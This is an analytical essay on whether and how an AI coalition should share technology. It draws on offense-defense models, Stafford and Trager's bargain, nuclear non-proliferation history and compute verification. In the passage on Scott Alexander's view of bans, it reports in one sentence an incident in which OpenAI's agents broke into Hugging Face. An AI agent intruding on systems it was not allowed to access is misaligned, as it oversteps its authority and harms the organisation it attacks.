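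Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker discovers before the people who could repair them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search at random. If each side finds 10, the attacker will have, on average, 9 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Giving both sides a much better AI tool could therefore increase hacking for a while and then almost end it.

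If attackers and defenders use the same tool to find software flaws, they are more likely to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this favours the defender, who can repair any flaw they both find. Sharing a flaw-finding tool may therefore be safer than sharing the software it examines, since a flaw in shared software exposes every member. But their model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. To gain a lasting advantage, defenders would have to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

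In both models, extra investment eventually favours the defence because defenders can then cover everything an attacker might target. They probably can't do this against missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the target. If both sides fire 10, an average of 2 missiles hit. If both fire 100, an average of 20 hit. Firing two interceptors at each missile would reduce the 20 to 4, but a ship can't fill the air around it with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn.

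An improvement in defence does not always make states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces can then keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. A coalition that slightly strengthened a very weak defence could therefore leave its members worse off, at least if the alternative was a series of wars they could survive.

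### When no defence keeps up

Some technologies may never give defenders the advantage. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world gets far better at policing individuals or solving global problems together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

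Bostrom's main example is an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs are so much harder to make. Altman's many defenders would be no use against such a bomb, because owning one does not protect a city from another. The threat of punishment would also not stop the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

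A technology's danger depends on how hard an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Biology may also be the hardest area to defend. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post that otherwise strongly favours open source, points out that even if people can protect their infrastructure, their bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

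Research intended for defence can also make attacks easier. The Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats describes how two laboratories in 2011 identified a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Such research is meant to improve pandemic prevention, but an attacker could also learn from the results which mutations to look for.

Equal technology may not protect even two cautious states from each other. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive almost unharmed, so each would have reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. American war plans did lean towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis until the mid-1960s, by which time both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack. Sharing submarine technology would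 have made both safer if it helped them hide their submarines, but would have endangered both if it helped them find each other's.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He suggests some narrow remedies as well as sweeping ones such as worldwide surveillance and stronger global government. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. Scientists would still benefit from the technology, but far fewer people would control it.

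### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a technology has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, whether deliberately or by accident. Even experienced holders can have accidents. In 2015 the American military's Dugway Proving Ground mistakenly sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states, as the Foresight Institute chapter recounts.

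If each holder independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*, where *n* is the number of holders. This is about 1 per cent for ten holders and 63 per cent for a thousand, which is the same risk that ten holders would run over a century.

Assuming that failures are independent can overstate or understate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If a shared flaw made all thousand holders' systems fail in the same year, that chance would be only 0.1 per cent, but a thousand catastrophes would happen at once. If no two failures ever happened in the same year, a catastrophe would be certain every year with a thousand holders. Deliberate attacks might also come in clusters, since the first would give other people the idea.

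How much defence helps depends on whether it improves as the number of holders grows. If defenders always stop 90 per cent of attempts, a thousand holders produce a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent, the same as a hundred holders with no defence. Altman argued that additional holders would strengthen the defence. A simple model of this gives every other holder an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping any attempt.

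| Holders | No defence | Defence stops 90% of attempts | Each other holder has a 1% chance of stopping an attempt | The same, but one attempt in ten is unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.004% | 9.5% |

On Altman's assumption, the risk rises until there are about a hundred holders and then falls almost to nothing, much like the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe found for investment. But if one attempt in ten cannot be stopped, the risk with a thousand holders is about 2,000 times higher than on Altman's assumption, and adding more holders raises it further. The many-defenders argument therefore has to hold for nearly every kind of attack the technology allows.

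The table also treats all holders as equally dangerous. If ten of the thousand each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1 per cent and, without any defence, the yearly risk would be 65 per cent. Excluding those ten would remove the risk, and excluding nine of them would reduce it to 10 per cent. A coalition that can recognise the few dangerous applicants can therefore admit many members with little added risk.

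### Open release, vetted sharing and early access

People who argue about sharing AI often have different policies in mind. Open release lets anyone download a system and change it. Vetted sharing, which the coalition would use, gives the technology only to parties that have met certain conditions. Early access gives defenders a temporary lead, for instance by letting them use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can get the model.

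Astral Codex Ten reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI in 2026. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, doubts that many models will meet that condition for long, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Even if a developer trains its model to refuse to hack, anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Supporters of open release worry more about dependence on a few companies. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use.

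Alexander is neutral on whether to ban open models now. He thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. His examples are 9/11, Covid and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so he expects an attack with a few victims to prompt a ban before a much worse one becomes possible.

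Alexander's own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI progress very fast, so nobody might attempt an attack while AI is moving from the first level to the second. To illustrate, if attempts occurred at random once every two years on average and AI took six months to make that move, the chance of no attempt in between, and so no warning, would be about 78 per cent. Alexander thinks AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At four attempts a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14 per cent. But even a prompt ban would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

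Early access is valuable because open models lag behind closed ones. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the lag at about six months, close to the four to seven months that AISI found in cyber tasks. He suggests that during this time, closed AI systems could warn people about dangerous open ones and prepare for them, provided the closed systems reliably did what people wanted.

The model of software flaws illustrates how much a head start could help. Suppose a new tool lets each side find 50 of a program's 100 flaws instead of 10. If both sides get it at once, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 25. If the defenders get it first and have repaired 80 flaws by the time the attacker has found its 50, the attacker can use only 10. But if the defenders have found 80 and repaired only 20, the attacker can use 40. Defenders need time to make repairs as well as find flaws, so a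 six-month head start will do little for a hospital that takes a year to update its computers.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A bank that receives the tool can protect itself, but a small charity without it will be no safer when attackers eventually get it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few people at a small number of private companies decide who may work with the most advanced AI. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors and that more of the best researchers should be looking for them.

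Bostrom gives some support to this view. Developers can test a system's abilities more directly than its safety, so they can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. Outside scrutiny may therefore help safety research most. He thinks openness about safety methods and goals is probably beneficial, even though openness about source code and scientific results may not be. A coalition could likewise publish its safety research and share its designs only among members.

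The main weakness of vetted sharing is that one leak can turn it into open release. If each of ten members had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a design each year, the design would have a 60 per cent chance of staying secret for one year and an 8 per cent chance of staying secret for five. Members can reduce this risk by letting one another use a system without sharing the means to copy it, much as Bostrom's DNA companies would sell DNA but not the machines that make it. The recipients would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off, which is partly what they joined the coalition to avoid.

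### Whether dispersed power needs strong defences

If some attacks are cheap and very hard to stop, it may seem that a few governments must keep the most powerful technology to themselves. An attacker needs to find only one unprotected target, so a defender has to protect them all. Even if defences worked against most weapons, a single cheap weapon with no defence would be enough to make spreading the technology a disaster. On this view, whoever develops the technology first should restrict it before it becomes cheaper to copy.

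This argument leaves out deterrence. People are easy to kill, yet most societies are fairly peaceful, partly because would-be murderers expect to be caught. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if it escapes detection and loses *L* if it is caught, and the chance of being caught is *c*. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − *c*)*G* is greater than *cL*, so a potential attacker that weighs its interests will hold back when *c* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. Large attacks also tend to involve more people and preparation, either of which could give them away.

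Deterrence fails when attackers don't care what happens to them, can't be identified, or expect to win before anyone can respond. A party with superintelligent AI might build weapons underground or in space, where its rivals could not see them or strike back. The case for dispersing power is therefore much stronger while defenders can see attacks and survive them.

In a Foresight Institute chapter, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose multipolar active shields to deal with attackers that deterrence would not stop. Automated systems would analyse data from widely distributed sensors and stop an attack in progress. If one part of a shield went rogue, the other parts would need enough combined force to stop it.

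The three writers admit that this would require almost unimaginable surveillance, because an attack with biotechnology or nanotechnology could start in a small laboratory, with general-purpose equipment and processes too small to see. A coalition that cannot watch so closely has more reason to share selectively. It can share software-repair tools fairly freely, but it should be much more careful with anything that would help someone design a pathogen. Since one AI system may be able to repair software and help design a pathogen, members would have to accept limits on how they use what they receive.

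## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

A leader with little to gain from its rivals' discoveries might still share useful technology of its own with a rival that agreed to stop working on whatever the leader most feared. The third premise holds only if some deal of this kind would leave both sides better off than a race would.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines the bargain with a mathematical model of two states developing AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civil nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons.

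### How the bargain works

Each state's knowledge is counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In every period, both states decide whether to pay for research. A state that does research makes at most one discovery and may cause an accident. An accident can be a system that goes wrong, one that criminals misuse, or one that makes an international crisis more dangerous. It harms both states, whichever caused it. At the end of the period, the state with more knowledge decides how much to share.

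Each discovery is useful immediately. If both states have it, they split the benefit, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. One discovery is also "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but nobody knows beforehand which one. Once a state reaches it first, that state gains something in every later period, the other loses something, and neither has any more decisions to make.

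Without an agreement, the two states usually race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both keep going until one makes the breakthrough, no matter how far behind the other is. Otherwise, a state that falls too far behind gives up.

Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently. Each side keeps to the deal because it fears a return to the race, so no court or outside power has to enforce it.

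The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader no longer has to worry that the laggard will overtake it. Both can expect half as many accidents, since only one of them is experimenting. In practice, they would have to agree on what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could simply hand over all its research up to a certain date.

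This bargain avoids a race by letting the leader win. If transformative AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, the laggard would be agreeing to the leader's decisive strategic advantage. A coalition that wants to prevent domination would need the leader to accept limits too, for example by sharing the breakthrough itself. The model does not cover this bargain, which would be harder to reach.

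### When both sides would keep to it

The size of the gap strongly affects whether the bargain holds. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period, and the other quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that one period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that the leader's next discovery is the breakthrough | 0.1 |
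| λφ | Chance of an accident (φ) times the loss it causes each state (λ), for each state doing research | 0.25 |
| α | Total benefit of one discovery per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period after the breakthrough | 1 |
| κ | Loser's loss per period after the breakthrough | 4 |

With δ at 0.95, a payoff received every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times a single payoff. Losing the race therefore lowers a state's total discounted payoff by 80. A discovery is worth 9 to each state if both have it, and 18 to the leader if only the leader has it.

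Let *V* be the value of the agreement to the laggard, on top of what it already earns from its existing knowledge. In each period it loses 0.25 to the leader's accidents. There is a 40 per cent chance that the leader makes a discovery. One discovery in ten ends the game and costs the laggard 80, while the other nine each bring it an older discovery worth 9. The chance that the game continues into the next period is 96 per cent. So

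*V* = −0.25 + 0.95 × [0.4 × (0.1 × −80 + 0.9 × 9) + 0.96*V*],

which gives *V* ≈ −2.4. The value is negative because the laggard expects to lose eventually, but it will still cooperate if racing is worse.

The same method gives the value of a race in which both states pay for research and either can win. It also shows that the leader is tempted to cheat just after it makes a discovery. Before the discovery, the agreement is worth 37.2 to the leader. Afterwards, the leader can share an older discovery, which reduces that value by 9 to 28.2, or share nothing and race with a lead one discovery larger.

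| Gap | Laggard cooperates | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | Leader defects |

The leader and the laggard both keep to the agreement only when the gap between them is 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race, and at a gap of 3 or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing.

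Lower stakes can make the bargain harder to reach, because the leader shares partly out of fear of losing. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard will accept the deal at any gap, but the leader will never offer it. Even with a lead of one discovery, racing is worth 29.4 to the leader and sharing only 28.2.

Whether the states can strike a bargain also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, both states want them first so badly that no gap between the two allows a bargain. If their value is moderate, a very large gap can still allow one when accidents are harmful enough, because the leader will keep sharing to stop the laggard from experimenting.

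Today's AI developers are hard to place in this model because nobody knows how many discoveries the lag of a few months between open and closed models represents, or how far off a breakthrough is. The example mainly shows that the bargain can fail because a coalition loses either a close rival that thinks it can win or a leader that no longer fears anyone.

### Why technology can work where cash fails

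A leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume racing. Regular payments look safer, but the leader keeps making discoveries without sharing them, so the gap grows. The laggard becomes less of a threat, and eventually the leader has no reason to pay.

The laggard can foresee this, so it will resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, which means neither side makes the deal at all. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume the race is as credible after ten years as after one.

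Cash is most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, payments may last so long that the laggard is content to take them. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only cash works.

Giving the laggard online access to an AI model, without the means to copy it, would limit leaks. But it seems to have the same flaw as cash, because the laggard learns little, the gap grows, and the leader can cut off access once it no longer fears the laggard. A coalition may have to choose between protecting its technology and giving weaker members a reason to trust the leader.

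### Cheating in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. While it tries to overtake the leader, it keeps receiving the leader's older discoveries. But it can't use its own discoveries until it is ready to reveal them, and an accident would reveal its secret research.

In some cases the prospect of cheating ruins the bargain, since a leader that expects it will not share. In others, the laggard has no reason to cheat. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or very harmful, a small chance of winning does not justify secret research. For some values of these factors, the laggard would hold back even if nobody could catch it, because it is getting useful technology for free.

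They then suppose that the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share one on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made a new one. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each year and must share one every three years, it has a 22 per cent chance of finding nothing in any three-year stretch. If it starts two discoveries ahead, three such stretches in a row would leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating. The chance of this in the first nine years is only about 1 per cent, but an agreement that lasts for decades has many more chances to collapse. Even so, the bargain can hold if discoveries are neither too likely nor too valuable and the breakthrough is probably far away.

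In each of these versions, only one side is unable to see what the other is doing, so they do not show that the bargain would survive if neither side could. Stafford and Trager think that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because it would require new staff and equipment, and that a leader could hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it. Hiring would reveal less if AI systems did most of the research, although a secret project would still need many chips. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, which would make it depend on inspection.

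### What a two-player model leaves out

A real leader has several rivals, some further behind than others. If it tried to make the deal in the example separately with rivals one, two and three discoveries behind, only the rival two behind would get an agreement that both sides kept.

A laggard may also have several possible suppliers. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons through the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", states that block the trade. The United States and the Soviet Union closed one route to the bomb, but Gheorghe warns that the conditions for thwarting competition among suppliers may be eroding. If a laggard can get the same technology elsewhere, the leader's threat to stop sharing is much weaker.

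Theft would also undermine the bargain. In the model, a state gains knowledge only through its own research or as a gift from the leader. If a laggard two discoveries behind stole one, it would be only one behind and would then do better by racing. The leader would therefore need to protect its unshared work even from a laggard that kept its promise to do no research.

The model also assumes that the loser survives and keeps benefiting from what it knows. If the winner could destroy the loser, κ should be much higher than 4. Raising it to 40 in the same equations raises the workable gap from 2 to 5 or 6. A leader that far ahead would still share, to remove even a small chance of disaster, but a close rival would be less willing to let the leader win. Neither state in the model can attack the other's laboratories, though a frightened laggard might prefer an attack to either racing or cooperating.

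### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest real example of the bargain is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the IAEA. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to give up their weapons, with no deadline. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are now nine, although about 40 countries are thought capable of building nuclear weapons.

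Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it, but offered no technology in exchange. Other countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. The superpowers revised the draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

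Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Some countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, but most were far enough away that help with nuclear energy was worth more to them than a weapons programme. Dane Swango, whose history of the negotiations they discuss, rejects this reading. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up weapons, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. The link between help and restraint seems to have strengthened after India's nuclear test in 1974. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some states to join.

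The NPT is only a partial test of the model, because some countries already had nuclear weapons and a latecomer could no longer be the first to get them. Many countries also had another reason for restraint, since an ally had promised to protect them with its own nuclear weapons. An AI coalition whose members had no such protection would have to offer them more in return for restraint.

### Whether civil aid helped countries build the bomb

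Sharing technology can defeat the purpose of the bargain if it helps the recipient make what it promised not to make. In 1955, Canada agreed to build a research reactor called CIRUS for India, which promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first uranium fuel, according to a 2006 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 nuclear test.

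Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was typical by compiling more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar pattern in 2014 for IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, points out that nearly every nuclear-armed country received substantial help from a more advanced nuclear state.

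These patterns do not prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. The two halves of the bargain may therefore work against each other, since the shared technology could make a bomb easier to build.

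*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) makes the strongest case that the danger is overstated. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had an energy programme, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction, and never pursued nuclear weapons. Another 17 countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity to a grid. Seven of those had no energy programme at the time, and five more started building power reactors only after their weapons programmes had begun.

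That leaves five countries whose energy programmes came first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Some of these cases are doubtful. Iran began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq, while work on its reactor was suspended. Only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Of the 33 countries that had an energy programme without already pursuing weapons, about 15 per cent went on to pursue them. Miller found no significant difference between countries with and without energy programmes in how likely they were to start a weapons programme. Among countries with weapons programmes, those that also had energy programmes were not significantly more likely to complete a bomb.

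Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so both could be right. CIRUS was a research reactor and would not count as an energy programme in Miller's data. Fuhrmann counted agreements on research reactors and training as well as power stations. Scientific training can help a country develop weapons long before it generates nuclear electricity.

Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks political pressure offsets this, partly because a programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and partly because it gives a country more to lose. When he wrote, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports, so a country that broke the rules risked losing its fuel.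 As early as the 1970s, the United States used its position as a supplier to fully or partly block sales of sensitive technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to get stronger safeguards on them.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its promise because the laggard could return to the race, whereas in Miller's account the laggard keeps its promise because it depends on the leader's fuel. A coalition would need both kinds of pressure, but whatever increases one tends to reduce the other. Members with complete designs can threaten to develop the technology on their own, while members given a service that the coalition can switch off depend on the coalition.

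A supplier can't use the threat of a cutoff to restrain a country that doesn't yet depend on its technology. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed before the reactors were finished, so North Korea never had a working nuclear power station that sanctions could have shut down. It tested a bomb in 2006.

### A leader that stopped sharing with an ally

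Leaders can break promises to allies as well as rivals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the attempts from 1944 to 1951 to prevent a nuclear arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. During those years, the United States ended its atomic partnership with Britain.

Under the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt joined British atomic research to the much larger American project. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to third parties. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of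 Congress knew that the wartime agreement existed.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb, tested one in October 1952, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and Britain and the United States signed a new agreement that July.

This is roughly what the model predicts when the leader is far ahead. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and Britain's return to independent research was not much of a threat. By 1958 Britain had shown that it could build the weapons anyway, so secrecy achieved less and cooperation could save both countries duplicated work. But the Soviet Union had also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which gave the Americans another reason to pool research with their allies.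 Britain never agreed to give up the bomb, so the case tests only the leader's half of the bargain.

The rupture shows why a coalition needs to consider who is promising to share technology. Roosevelt could commit his own administration, but not a later Congress that had not heard of the commitment. An agreement to share AI would face the same problem if a government promised technology that private companies owned, or if its successor did not want to honour the deal.

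### Sharing that protects the giver

A country that leads in a technology sometimes gains from sharing it even if it gets nothing in return. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Between 1961 and 1963, it shared basic designs for such locks with the Soviet Union. Each superpower had reason to fear that a rogue officer on the other side might start a war, so locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans too.

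More complex safety devices are harder to share. Engineers often have to work closely together to pass on skills that drawings can't convey, and they may reveal how their own weapons work. Unless the two sides trust each other, the more advanced side may decide the risk is too great. The United States later withheld complex safety technology from other nuclear states that might have found it useful.

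The equivalent for AI would be sharing methods of testing systems or keeping them under control. A coalition could start with these methods, because the leader benefits when the laggard has fewer accidents. But safety methods alone would not secure the laggard's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers a deal partly because it fears the laggard's accidents, so making the laggard safer could leave the leader less willing to share anything else.

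### Enforcing sharing through chips

A leader may be more trustworthy if it cannot stop sharing. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and some researchers have proposed adding tamper-resistant components to these chips to enforce agreed rules on their use. Members might use these components to block one another's training runs, but they could also use them to make sharing automatic.

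For example, the chips could stop working unless their owner deposited an encrypted copy of each finished model with the coalition. After an agreed delay, perhaps six months, the other members would receive the keys. The leader would keep its lead, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but could not later refuse to share its models.

The worked example suggests that this could make a large difference. Before it makes its next discovery, the leader values the agreement at 37.2 and a race at no more than 30.5, however far ahead it is, so it would sign at any gap. It breaks the agreement at a gap of 3 only because, once it has a new discovery, it does better by sharing nothing. If chips made the transfer automatic, the agreement could hold at every gap of 2 or more, but a rival only one discovery behind would still prefer to race.

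Chips can enforce less than the model assumes, though. They could release a trained AI model, but not the ideas in researchers' heads or the lessons from failed experiments. A laggard that received only finished AI models might learn too little to remain a credible rival. The leader could also find a way to disable the new components, or train on older chips that lack them, so the other members would still need to know what hardware it had.

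Automatic sharing would also continue if a recipient turned hostile. The members could let the leader halt a transfer in an emergency, but the leader could then break its promise to share by declaring an emergency. If halting a transfer required a vote, the leader would have to trust the other members to cut off a hostile recipient in time.

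## What mutual inspection can detect

To hold its members to an agreement, a coalition has to know how much computing hardware each member has and what it is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, splits this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each member is really doing the work it declares, and that it isn't doing other large-scale computing work elsewhere. The second task is harder, because even complete openness at every known site doesn't rule out a hidden one.

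Technology-sharing gives inspectors a third task, which is to detect whether a leader has broken its promise to share by keeping a discovery to itself. A new training method may take up only a few pages of code, so it is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) rates how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. It judges that states could already verify a joint project that pools resources, but not rules about what data centres compute. It expects those rules to become verifiable after five years of serious work, while detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify. On these ratings, a coalition could verify its members' contributions to a joint project years before it could verify that none of them was pursuing a forbidden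 one.

### Chip production and sales

AI chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add that only one company makes the lithography machines these plants depend on, and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need.

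Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' output with their sales, and with a register of who owns each chip and where it is. They could then visit data centres and look for a random sample of serial numbers. If a member declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras and checks at the exits would make it hard for a member to show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

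Scher and Thiergart think a register and physical counts could be ready in less than a year if governments wanted them. Chips that report their own location would take at least two years. A state with physical access to such a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it and make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The main gap in detection is the existing stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have made 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has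 located hold only 15 per cent of the total.

### Data centres and their power use

Satellites can identify a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power) draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

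Smaller facilities look more ordinary, but they take longer to train a powerful model. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The times in the table assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
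|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Cooling towers or chillers on a very large scale | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 7.9 years | 790 years |

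Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

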